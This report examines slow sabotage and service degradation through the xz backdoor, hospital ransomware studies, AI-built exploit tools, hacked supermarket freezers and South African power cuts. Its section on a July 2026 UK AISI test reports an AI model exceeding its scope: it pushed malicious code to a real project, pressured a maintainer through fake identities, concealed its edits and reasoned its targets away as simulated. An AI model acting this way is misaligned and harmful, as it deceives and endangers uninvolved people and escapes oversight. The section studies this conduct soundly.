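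In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, useful changes to xz. The following spring, two other names appeared on the project's mailing list and complained about how slowly it was moving. One told Collin that nothing would improve until xz had a new maintainer. Neither had much history elsewhere online, and many investigators think they were fake accounts working with Jia Tan, though nobody has proved it. Collin answered that he had been dealing with long-term health problems, that xz was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a larger role.

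By early 2023 Jia Tan could add code without Collin's approval, and soon began publishing new versions of xz. The February 2024 version contained a backdoor, hidden code that lets someone get around a system's security. On certain Linux systems, it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands remotely.

The backdoor had a flaw that caused errors in a common testing tool. Jia Tan attributed the errors to an ordinary compatibility problem and published a new version in March that stopped them. Other developers accepted this explanation. They had little reason to doubt it, because new releases often cause errors of this kind and Jia Tan had been fixing such problems for two years.

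Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor later that month. He was measuring the database's performance when he noticed that remote logins to his test machine used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than they should. He also remembered the odd errors from a few weeks before. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first backdoored release. By then the bad versions had reached mostly test editions of Linux, whose distributors quickly withdrew them.

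The restarting computers that exposed Stuxnet and the slow logins that exposed the xz backdoor were ordinary reliability problems. Most people would have restarted the computer or put up with the half-second delay. Freund investigated partly because he was already measuring small delays, and he might have missed a slightly more efficient backdoor.

Jia Tan patiently gained access to the xz project, but the case does not show slow damage. Nobody knows what the backdoor was for. Its owner might have wanted to spy on people, or to shut down thousands of servers in an afternoon, which would have been an acute catastrophe. But anyone in Jia Tan's position could also have degraded the software gradually. Honest maintainers introduce bugs all the time, so a dishonest one could add a few more each year and pass them off as mistakes.

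There is no public evidence that AI played any part in the xz backdoor. No one has publicly identified Jia Tan, who may have been one person or several.

### The UK test of July 2026

Two years later, an AI model also used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could break into computer systems by having each try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models access to the real internet, as it usually did at the time, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. The public cannot use the models in this form.

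In one run, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, researched the maintainers of a real open-source project on GitHub, submitted a change containing malicious code, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) adds that the model also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. One person became suspicious and opened the code in a sandbox.

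AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, spread over ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it considered some cases near misses because avoiding harm had depended on people being alert.

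Mistakes in the test explain part of this behavior. In several runs, an error in the instructions led the model to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. AISI had also not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary before. But in some runs, Mythos 5 targeted outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

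AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so they went unnoticed for about three days even though AISI specializes in testing dangerous models.

### Replaying the attack

In the original run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", so it may have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this possibility for AISI by replaying the attack with changes.

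A model on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet connection was real. In some replays they let the model continue, with a program simulating the internet's responses. In others they asked it about the maintainer instead.

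After about four additions of information that made the harm clear, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When left to carry on, it attacked anyway, including in all 25 replays with the full 16 additions. The researchers counted preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action as continuing the attack. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only three of 25 replays.

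The model also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers to a direct question, it cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers have such a file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewards models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the task. This explanation is tentative because they had no access to Anthropic's training data.

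Motivated reasoning could make it harder to establish why an AI system caused a fault. Investigators often have a written record of an AI's reasoning, which they rarely have for a human saboteur. But if the record describes the target as simulated, a reader may conclude that the action was harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident.

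Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". In September, Anthropic had reviewed four other security incidents involving its models and found two recurring problems. The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a task.

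### Results for newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them several times. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs. The rate was much lower for Anthropic's later models, at 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 (one run in 300) and zero for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

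Both trends are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89 percent of its runs that the responses it got were fabricated, so it might behave better when it thinks the consequences are real. Anthropic's newer models often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, and they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 percent of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently credit training. A test that the newer models could not recognize would help settle the question, but such tests are getting harder to build.

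When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. When the later Anthropic models held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 might therefore have attacked even more often if the obstacles had been smaller.

### Improvised deception and patient campaigns

The July test shows that an AI model working on an ordinary assignment can deceive real people without being told to. It can apply much the same social pressure that someone apparently put on Lasse Collin, and try to hide what it did when challenged. AISI wrote that it had not previously seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

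All the unsanctioned actions fell within four days, so they do not show a model carrying out a long, patient campaign. Jia Tan did useful work for more than two years before adding the backdoor, while Mythos 5 went almost straight to the malicious code and the fake accounts. Mythos 5 was also trying to solve a puzzle, and damaging the project would have been a side effect. A slow saboteur has to want the damage itself and avoid causing too much at once. AISI found no sign of either in Mythos 5.

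The test also wasn't designed to find out whether a model could do what Jia Tan did. A model would have to keep the same hidden aim through many separate tasks and pass up early chances to attack so that people would trust it more. Each run of the test gave a model a single task, which ended when the model found the protected data or ran out of time.

AISI observed an agent (a model working on its own through many steps) leaving public messages on GitHub for other agents attempting the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found the accounts and used them. The agents were still trying to solve the exercise, but an attack can evidently outlast the run that began it. If each run leaves behind what the next one needs, a longer campaign might not require a single model with a good memory.

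A patient person with a long-term plan would need AI only for the labor. Whoever wrote as Jia Tan had to produce good code and friendly emails for more than two years to gain control of one project. With a model doing most of the writing, the same person could perhaps have tried this on dozens of projects at once.

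## Ransomware attacks on hospitals and other everyday services

Ransomware gangs have to tell their victims about the attack to get paid, unlike the saboteurs at Natanz, who tried to keep the plant's engineers from learning that anyone was attacking them. Hospitals are frequent targets, and researchers have measured how the attacks affect patients. Criminals have also begun to delegate parts of the work to AI.

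### How an attack unfolds in a hospital

Many ransomware attackers rent their software from a specialist group in return for a share of the ransom. An attack often starts with an email that tricks an employee into installing malicious software, or with a known flaw in a program that the hospital has not updated. The intruders may explore the network for days or weeks, copying patient files and looking for the backups. Eventually they encrypt the hospital's data and leave a ransom note. Technicians usually disconnect the remaining computers to stop the malware from spreading, so the hospital also loses the use of systems that the attackers never reached.

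When ransomware locks a hospital's records, doctors can no longer look up a patient's allergies or last scan. Nurses write orders on paper, and laboratories phone in results or send someone with a printout. Delivering a service without its usual automated system is called manual fallback, and many staff have had little practice at it. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a survey of trainee surgeons at a trauma center hit by ransomware. Trainees who were good with digital systems struggled to adapt to manual ones, and senior surgeons had to teach them.

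Some of the failures are hard to foresee. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, collected 316 reported harms, including electronic door locks that kept patients from life-saving treatment and failures in fetal monitoring. Of these reports, 132 came from published studies and 184 from Reddit posts, which are weaker evidence because outsiders can seldom check them.

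A hospital in this condition may ask ambulances to take patients elsewhere (diversion), but patients who come in anyway can overwhelm it. An early draft of *Hacked to Pieces?* by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay recounts that emergency nurses in Silverdale, Washington, reportedly called 911 during a 2022 attack because they were "drowning" in patients.

Many attacks are much milder. Attacks on American health care providers from 2016 through 2021 disrupted care in 44 percent of cases, according to a University of Minnesota summary. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* puts the share for hospitals alone at nearly 75 percent.

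### Deaths in attacked hospitals

The best estimate of the harm to patients comes from the published version of *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026). It links a database of ransomware attacks from 2016 through 2021 to hospitals' bills to Medicare, the US public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. The published comparison covers 148 attacked hospitals, while the draft counted 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals.

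Hospitals treated 17 to 24 percent fewer patients in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In the draft paper, ambulance arrivals fell by 26 percent and outpatient imaging revenue by 44 percent.

Deaths are harder to compare, because a hospital under attack may admit different patients than usual. The researchers therefore concentrated on patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. But people who are still in a hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently left, so some extra deaths among them would be normal. To remove that effect, the researchers subtracted the same difference at hospitals that were not under attack:

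extra deaths = (S₁ − L₁) − (S₀ − L₀)

S is the death rate among patients still in the hospital on the day of the attack, and L is the death rate among patients whose stay ended in the five weeks before it. The subscript 1 stands for attacked hospitals and 0 for comparison hospitals. The full calculation also adjusts for age, chronic illness, intensive care and several other factors that affect a patient's chance of dying.

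The attack added 1.27 percentage points to the death rate compared with similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state, and 1.40 points compared with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. That is about 13 or 14 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients already in the hospital. Neprash and colleagues express it as a rise of 34 to 38 percent, relative to an average death rate of about 3.7 percent. The patients already in the hospital were sicker than average, so the percentage increase over their own normal risk was smaller.

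The size of the effect is quite uncertain. The first estimate has a standard error of 0.44 points and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 points. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the estimate to 1.15 points, which is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold. The estimated increase in the draft, which used a broader group of comparison hospitals, was only 0.77 points.

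The draft also found no similar rise when it counted deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Some attacks may have hastened deaths that would have happened within weeks anyway, or the longer period may include too many unrelated deaths for an effect of this size to be detectable. The study covers only Medicare patients whose doctors bill the government directly, so it leaves out most people under 65, and its data end in 2021. It provides fairly good evidence that ransomware kills some hospital patients, but not a precise estimate of how many.

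### Crowding at the hospitals next door

On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit Scripps Health, which runs four hospitals in San Diego County. Scripps lost its electronic records and imaging systems, and the disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,857 visits to two nearby emergency departments that belonged to another health system and were working normally. It compared the four weeks of the attack with the four weeks before and the four weeks after.

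| At the two neighboring emergency departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area (minutes) | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

At neighboring hospitals, the number of patients who gave up and left more than doubled. The number of confirmed strokes also more than doubled, because several of the disabled hospitals normally treated stroke patients. The neighboring hospitals coped well with the strokes, and patients waited no longer for a brain scan than they had in April.

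The study has no comparison group in another city, so a seasonal change or a local outbreak could explain part of the increase. Daily visits did not fall back to their old level after the attack. If visits would have reached June's level without the attack, then the attack raised them by about 5 percent, rather than the 15 percent suggested by a comparison with April. Ambulance arrivals are better evidence because they fell most of the way back to their old level. Dameff and colleagues also had no data from the county's two other large health systems, and they did not measure deaths.

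Neprash and colleagues looked at deaths in hospitals near an attack and found no significant increase. AllMind AI's *'The Pitt' shows an ER getting shut down by a cyberattack* summarizes a study with a more alarming result, in which an attack cut patients' odds of surviving a cardiac arrest without severe brain damage by nearly 90 percent at nearby hospitals. Few people have a cardiac arrest near any one hospital in a month, so the estimate probably rests on a small number of patients.

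The harm an attack does seems to depend heavily on how long it lasts. The WannaCry malware infected more than 80 British hospitals in May 2017 and led to almost 20,000 canceled appointments, but a researcher halted it in less than a day. A later analysis, which Dameff and colleagues cite, found no increase in deaths that week.

### Attacks on suppliers and governments

A ransomware attack can badly affect a hospital without reaching the hospital's own computers. Change Healthcare, owned by the insurance company UnitedHealth, passes bills and payments between American health care providers and insurers. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year when the BlackCat ransomware gang attacked it in February 2024. The gang got in through a remote-access portal that required only a password.

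After the ransomware attack, UnitedHealth shut down Change Healthcare's systems, and pharmacies across the country could not check patients' insurance coverage. Some patients had to pay full price or go without. In an American Hospital Association survey the next month, 74 percent of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care and 94 percent reported a financial effect. Hospitals still had power, staff and working records, but the failure cascaded to them because they could not get paid. UnitedHealth lent providers billions of dollars to keep them open. The attackers also stole the records of about 190 million people.

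UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom in bitcoin. BlackCat's leaders apparently kept all of it and disappeared, leaving the partner who had carried out the attack unpaid and still holding the data. A second gang then demanded more money.

On 3 June 2024 the Qilin gang attacked Synnovis, a laboratory company that runs blood tests for several large hospitals and many family doctors in south-east London. Hospitals could not match donated blood to patients as quickly as usual, so they relied on type O, which is safer to give to people whose blood type is unknown, and national stocks of it ran low. The two most affected hospital groups postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures.

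Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death. The death became public only in June 2025, a year after the attack. King's College Hospital said that the patient had died unexpectedly and that its investigation had identified several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The hospital didn't say that the patient would have lived if the result had come on time, and probably nobody can know.

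Costa Rica had the broadest disruption of the three. In April 2022 the Conti gang broke into the finance ministry and took down the systems that collect taxes and clear goods through customs. Importers went back to paper while containers piled up. The government refused to pay, and Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president. At the end of May, another gang, Hive, attacked the public health service, which turned off its digital records and had to reschedule tens of thousands of appointments. The main tax and customs systems came back in June.

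The attacks on Costa Rica would count, if anything, as a small acute catastrophe. People knew within hours what had happened, and Conti publicly urged Costa Ricans to press their government to pay. But the second attack came only six weeks after the first, when the country's computer specialists were already busy with that one.

### Insurance, ransoms and the law

In 2016, Hollywood Presbyterian, a Los Angeles hospital, paid a $17,000 ransom after ten days without its systems. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* calls the incident the first highly publicized ransomware attack on a hospital. In 2024, UnitedHealth paid more than a thousand times as much. Between the two payments, insurers, governments and hospitals all changed how they dealt with ransomware.

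Insurers reacted quickly because they were losing money. In late 2021, American companies paid more than twice as much for cyber insurance as a year earlier, according to the broker Marsh. Many insurers also began requiring basic precautions, such as a second proof of identity for remote logins and backups that intruders cannot reach over the network. Prices have been falling since 2023. The precautions probably helped, but more insurers had also entered the market.

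Victims have become much less willing to pay. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs, reported that the share of its cases ending in payment fell from 85 percent in early 2019 to 25 percent in late 2024, though its clients are not a random sample of victims. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found that total payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to a little over $800 million in 2024. Better backups were one reason. Police operations against BlackCat and another large gang, LockBit, also disrupted the ransomware business, and the Change Healthcare affair showed that paying does not guarantee the return of the data.

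Attacks may not become rarer as fewer victims pay. If the average ransom stays the same and the share of victims who pay falls from 85 to 25 percent, a gang has to attack 3.4 times as many victims to earn what it did before. Many gangs would give up, but a gang that can use AI to make each attack much cheaper might not.

Several governments have considered banning ransom payments. North Carolina and Florida have prohibited their public agencies from paying since 2022. In July 2025 the British government said that it would ban payments by public bodies, including the National Health Service, and by operators of critical infrastructure. If criminals know that a hospital cannot pay, they have less reason to attack it. But a government would have to maintain the ban through the first few attacks, in which patients might die while gangs tested whether it would be enforced.

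A ban on ransom payments would take away an option that one American clinic used to recover quickly. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported that attackers demanded $1.5 million, and that the clinic negotiated them down to $435,000 over a weekend and was running again by the end of Monday. Paying was probably the right decision for the clinic's patients, although the money may well have funded attacks on other clinics. Nobody has shown convincingly that the American bans reduced attacks on the agencies they cover.

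Reporting rules are less controversial but have been slow to take effect. Since May 2025, Australia has required all but small businesses to report a ransom payment within 72 hours. The United States passed a law in 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report one within 24 hours, but the requirement depends on detailed regulations, and the government missed its October 2025 deadline for writing them.

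Recovery times have not clearly improved. In annual surveys by the security company Sophos, the share of health care organizations that fully recovered within a week fell from 54 percent in 2022 to 22 percent in 2024, before rising again in 2025. A hospital with good backups may still need weeks to check thousands of machines before reconnecting them. The clearest measurable result of efforts against ransomware is a fall in ransom payments, which helps hospital budgets but does not by itself keep services such as laboratories running.

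### Attack counts and the use of AI

Criminals made 445 ransomware attacks on hospitals and clinics in 2025, according to a count by the research company Comparitech that AllMind AI reports. *Hacked to Pieces?* uses a database of 374 attacks on American health care providers from 2016 through 2021. The two counts do not establish a trend, because Comparitech generally covers the whole world and includes attacks that only the criminals have claimed, but there is no sign that the problem is going away.

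AI's role in attacks changed quickly during 2026. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described an attacker with an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, that Google believed AI had helped develop. The software's makers did not yet know about the flaw, and this was the first such case Google had found. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that by September, Google's researchers had described a campaign in which AI agents planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. Google had still not seen an attack that was fully autonomous from beginning to end at that point, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

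*The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (Google, 2026), published on 16 November, reports that the company's researchers found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes how the system worked. It examined software updates as developers released them, identified the flaw each one repaired, and wrote an exploit for computers that had not yet installed the update. It could then try the exploit on real targets without a person directing each step. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed especially interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

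Accounts of the finding differ on how much the AI did alone. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Google had for the first time identified AI finding weaknesses and launching attacks "entirely on their own". *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes the step from update to exploit as having "no human in the loop". Mancini (2026) reports in The Hill that Google's analysts placed the current threat at a stage where AI carries out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Mancini's account fits the evidence better, because a person evidently set up the server and chose the kind of target before the AI did work that used to take a skilled programmer.

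AI can make attacks more frequent by shortening the time needed to turn a software update into an exploit. Suppose a hospital installs each update 30 days after its release, and a skilled attacker needs 25 days to build an exploit from it. The hospital is exposed for 5 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, almost six times as long, even though its own practices haven't changed. Installing updates faster would help, but rushed updates can cause outages, and AI is also finding new flaws that need to be fixed.

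John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, likewise told reporters that most attackers are still going after known problems that nobody has fixed, "just with much greater speed and scale". Matthews adds that some of the AI-written exploits failed and that the tools often left recognizable traces. Google did not disclose how many organizations exploit_agent had broken into, and the published accounts do not connect it to ransomware or to any hospital. It is therefore reasonable to expect such tools to increase attacks on hospitals, but nobody has measured an increase yet.

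### The refrigerator attacks

In October 2026, someone took control of refrigeration systems in French supermarkets over the internet. The Paris prosecutor's office counted around 700 victims. Three weeks later, in the early hours of 2 November, it happened again in other countries. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports more than 50 affected stores in Belgium, over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and a limited number in Sweden. Retailers said the attackers had set their freezers to 50°C. *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (ABC News, 2026) reports millions of dollars in losses and tons of spoiled food.

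No one publicly demanded money or claimed responsibility for either attack. A spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity center said it might never be possible to identify the attackers. Her agency worried that AI was contributing to a general rise in incidents, but did not know whether these attackers had used it.

The attackers hardly needed AI. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the French refrigerators were connected directly to the internet with default passwords, which anyone can look up. Most of the controllers were old models that their makers, Danfoss and Copeland, no longer updated. Danfoss had told customers in 2025 that it was ending support for such products, partly because continuing would bring new legal duties under a European law meant to make products safer. The strictest of those duties do not apply until December 2027.

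AI could matter more in attacks like these than in an attack on a well-defended bank. Many neglected devices are each worth little to a criminal, and until recently a person had to spend time on every one. An AI agent that can search for such devices and try known weaknesses makes it worthwhile to attack even a small business, such as a butcher's shop. A butcher's shop in Athens was attacked, and its owner said someone had turned a refrigeration unit up to 150°C. A technician regained control within two hours, and the meat was unharmed. The shop then switched off the refrigerators' Wi-Fi.

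These attacks resemble the threat model in that nobody announced them and their purpose is unknown, but the damage was obvious. When hundreds of freezers blow hot air at the same time, age is clearly not the cause. If the attackers had warmed each freezer by a few degrees, on different nights, managers might have blamed the compressors and called a repair company.

### Announced attacks and uncounted harm

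For the people inside an attacked hospital, ransomware is the opposite of slow degradation, because the failure has a clear date and cause and comes with a ransom note. Investigators may disagree about which gang was responsible, but no one spends months wondering whether the servers are just getting old, as they might if reliability declined slowly.

Across the United States, however, ransomware attacks on health care providers more than doubled between 2016 and 2021, and no single event marks the start of that rise. The rise fits the definition of chronic degradation, even though each attack has a known cause.

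Ransomware attacks barely change the national average for hospital availability. About 4 percent of US hospitals suffered an attack in those six years, or roughly one in 150 each year. Even if every attacked hospital had closed completely for three weeks, which is much worse than what happened, the average US hospital would have lost less than three and a half hours a year, leaving it available 99.96 percent of the time. A health minister looking only at that figure would see no reason to worry and would miss the risk to patients in San Diego in May 2021.

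The deaths are just as spread out. In 2023 McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 through 2021. The estimate is based on their earlier, mostly lower estimates and excludes patients not on Medicare. The total is close to the 50-death threshold in California's law on catastrophic AI risk, but that threshold applies only to deaths from a single incident, and these happened in dozens of hospitals over six years.

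No one knows which patients the attack killed, either, because the statistical method can show that more people died than expected but not which of them would otherwise have survived. Only a close review of each case could show that. King's College Hospital in London did such a review for one patient, but hospitals have little incentive to do them because the results could be used against them in court. Straw and colleagues add that some staff are discouraged from speaking, and that an attack may also disable the computer system for reporting harm to patients.

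## Years of power cuts in South Africa

Eskom, South Africa's state-owned power company, repeatedly ran short of electricity between late 2007 and May 2025 and cut off one area after another on a published schedule, usually for two to four hours at a time. South Africans call this load shedding. AI was not involved, so the case is evidence only about how a society behaves when a basic service fails for years and people cannot agree on the cause.

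Load shedding protects the grid from a national blackout. If demand exceeds supply by too much, generators start to disconnect, and the failure can spread until the whole country loses power. South Africa's neighbors have too little power to help restart its grid, so recovery could take weeks. Eskom accepted chronic degradation to avoid this outcome, and no national blackout occurred.

### Stages and the energy availability factor

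Eskom announces load shedding in stages from 1 to 8, and each stage removes roughly another 1,000 megawatts (MW) of demand. On a typical schedule, a household loses about an hour and a half of power a day for each stage, so it goes without electricity for about six hours a day at stage 4 and nine at stage 6.

The energy availability factor, or EAF, measures how much of Eskom's generating capacity is fit to run:

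EAF = 100% − planned maintenance − breakdowns − other losses

Each term is a percentage of the fleet's total capacity. The yearly figures come from *Utility-scale power generation statistics in South Africa 2024* (2025) by the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research body.

| Year | Average EAF (%) | Hours of load shedding | Energy cut, upper limit (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
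| 2016 | 76.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 78.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 71.8 | 127 | 192 |
| 2019 | 66.9 | 530 | 1,352 |
| 2020 | 65.0 | 859 | 1,798 |
| 2021 | 61.8 | 1,169 | 2,521 |
| 2022 | 58.1 | 3,773 | 11,529 |
| 2023 | 54.8 | 6,948 | 24,869 |
| 2024 | 59.8 | 1,656 | 4,126 |

In 2023, some part of South Africa was without power 79 percent of the time. The average cut was about 3,600 MW, between load-shedding stages 3 and 4. A household on the typical schedule would have lost power for about 1,550 hours and had electricity 82 percent of the time. By comparison, Puerto Ricans lost power for 36 hours in 2025, excluding major events.

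The energy availability factor (EAF) fell by three or four points a year from 2021 to 2023, while the hours of load shedding more than tripled in 2022 alone. A grid with spare capacity can lose some of it without customers noticing, but once the spare capacity is gone, every further breakdown leads to a power cut. Someone tracking only power cuts would have seen no problem in 2017 and would have thought 2022 much worse than 2021, although the plants declined at about the same rate in both years.

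(CSIR also reports "days" of load shedding, but it gets them by dividing the hours by 24. That gives 157 days for 2022, when South Africans had power cuts on more than 200.)

### Why the power stations failed

The first shortage happened because South Africa did not build enough power plants. In 1998 officials warned that the country would run out of spare capacity by 2007 unless it acted. The government was considering privatizing Eskom, the state power company, and did not let it expand significantly until 2004. The power cuts began in late 2007, as predicted, and in January 2008 some of the world's largest platinum and gold mines had to shut. Two huge coal plants, Medupi and Kusile, were supposed to solve the problem, but they opened years late, well over budget and with technical faults.

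Late construction explains the worst years less well, because by 2023 South Africa had enough power stations but too many of them were broken. Eskom had no load shedding in 2016 and 2017, when its plants were available more than three quarters of the time. In 2024 it cut load shedding by more than three quarters without adding any new plants.

Deferred maintenance is a better explanation. In January 2015 Eskom's chief executive, Tshediso Matona, admitted that the company had neglected maintenance for years to keep the lights on. Maintenance means switching a generating unit off, which is hard to justify when the country is already short of power. But skipping maintenance makes the unit more likely to break down, and a breakdown worsens the shortage. Jan Oberholzer, the chief operating officer, later gave twelve years of neglect as the main reason for load shedding.

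Debt made the power cuts harder to end. Eskom had borrowed heavily to build the Medupi and Kusile power stations, and the regulator often refused the price increases Eskom asked for, partly because it thought the company was wasteful. In 2023 the government agreed to take over R254 billion (about $14 billion) of the debt. According to the South African government, one condition was an independent assessment of every coal-fired station.

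Corruption contributed to several of these problems. Criminals swapped good coal for poor coal or added rocks to make up the weight, and boilers burning this coal produced less power. André de Ruyter, Eskom's chief executive from 2020 to early 2023, said that spending on fuel oil at the Tutuka power station dropped by about R100 million a month after managers tightened the controls. He estimated total theft at R1 billion a month and described staff hiding spare parts so that the company would buy more. Hiding parts can delay repairs, which lengthens outages even if equipment doesn't break more often.

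### The dispute over sabotage

De Ruyter thought criminals were also breaking the plants on purpose. After resigning, he described "a sustained campaign of sabotage" to Parliament in his *Submission to Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2023).

At least two of his examples are convincing. In November 2021, someone cut the supports of a pylon carrying power to the coal conveyor at the Lethabo station, and the station nearly lost all of its 3,558 MW. A year later, a contractor at Camden removed an oil plug from a bearing, which repeatedly tripped the burners and took a unit out of service. The contractor confessed to doing this deliberately.

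Other items on De Ruyter's list are ambiguous. An extension cord dropped into a transformer at Matimba caused three cooling units to shut down, but a tired worker could have dropped it by accident. The list also includes an unlawful strike and the president's decision to send soldiers, which shows only that the president took the threat seriously. De Ruyter counted the many "inexplicable" incidents as evidence too, but old and badly maintained plants have many of these without sabotage. He mentioned more than 25 arrests, but these covered theft of diesel and fuel oil as well as tampering. He no longer had access to Eskom's documents, and he withheld his sources' names because he feared for their safety.

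The suspected motive made the causes even harder to separate. De Ruyter told a radio interviewer that people at Tutuka broke equipment so that maintenance contractors would be paid to repair it, as Luvhengo (2022) reported in *Sabotage is adding one level of load-shedding, André de Ruyter says*. A single broken pump could therefore be a case of sabotage, corruption and poor maintenance at once. Unless someone confesses, such a failure is recorded as a breakdown.

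In the same interview, De Ruyter attributed "a stage or two" of load shedding to crime, including coal theft and sabotage. Daily Investor, a South African business site, later reported his estimate as about two stages from sabotage alone. He does not seem to have explained how he arrived at his estimate.

If the estimate is right, a minister and De Ruyter could both be truthful if the minister called crime a minor cause of the plants' decline and De Ruyter called it a major cause of load shedding. Eskom's fleet has a capacity of about 49,000 MW, so the fall in its EAF between 2016 and 2022 took away roughly 9,000 MW. The one or two stages attributed to crime amount to 1,000 to 2,000 MW, or between a tenth and a quarter of that decline. But when Eskom shed load in 2022, it cut only about 3,000 MW on average, so without the crime, between a third and two thirds of the power cuts might not have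 happened.

Officials' positions also shifted. In March 2023, the month he became the country's first electricity minister, Kgosientsho Ramokgopa said the problems at Kusile had "nothing to do with so-called corruption", according to TimesLIVE's *Kusile headache has nothing to do with 'so-called corruption', says electricity minister* (2023). Daily Maverick reported that two weeks later he attributed one station's problems largely to corruption. By the middle of the year, his comments about sabotage were similar to De Ruyter's.

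Parliament did not settle the matter, and the governing party, the African National Congress (ANC), voted down a full inquiry. The committee's chairman eventually complained of a "theatre of speculation", the Mail & Guardian reported. De Ruyter had relied partly on a privately funded intelligence report, which the news site News24 described as "stuffed with wild and uncorroborated allegations", according to Polity. State investigators took the report more seriously and found 54 themes of alleged crime in it, Engineering News reported, and police were preparing more than 20 arrests over the coal cartels.

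Soldiers arrived at four power stations in December 2022, with at least ten at each, according to Daily Maverick (2022). The deployment grew to 2,700 soldiers in March 2023. Officials recorded at least 12 cases of crime or sabotage at Eskom's stations in about the first three weeks of the deployment, and Eskom said that crime continued at the guarded sites. Later in 2023, The Citizen reported that the soldiers had helped and that there had been no major incidents recently. By then, police had received 2,147 reports of crime at Eskom since April 2022.

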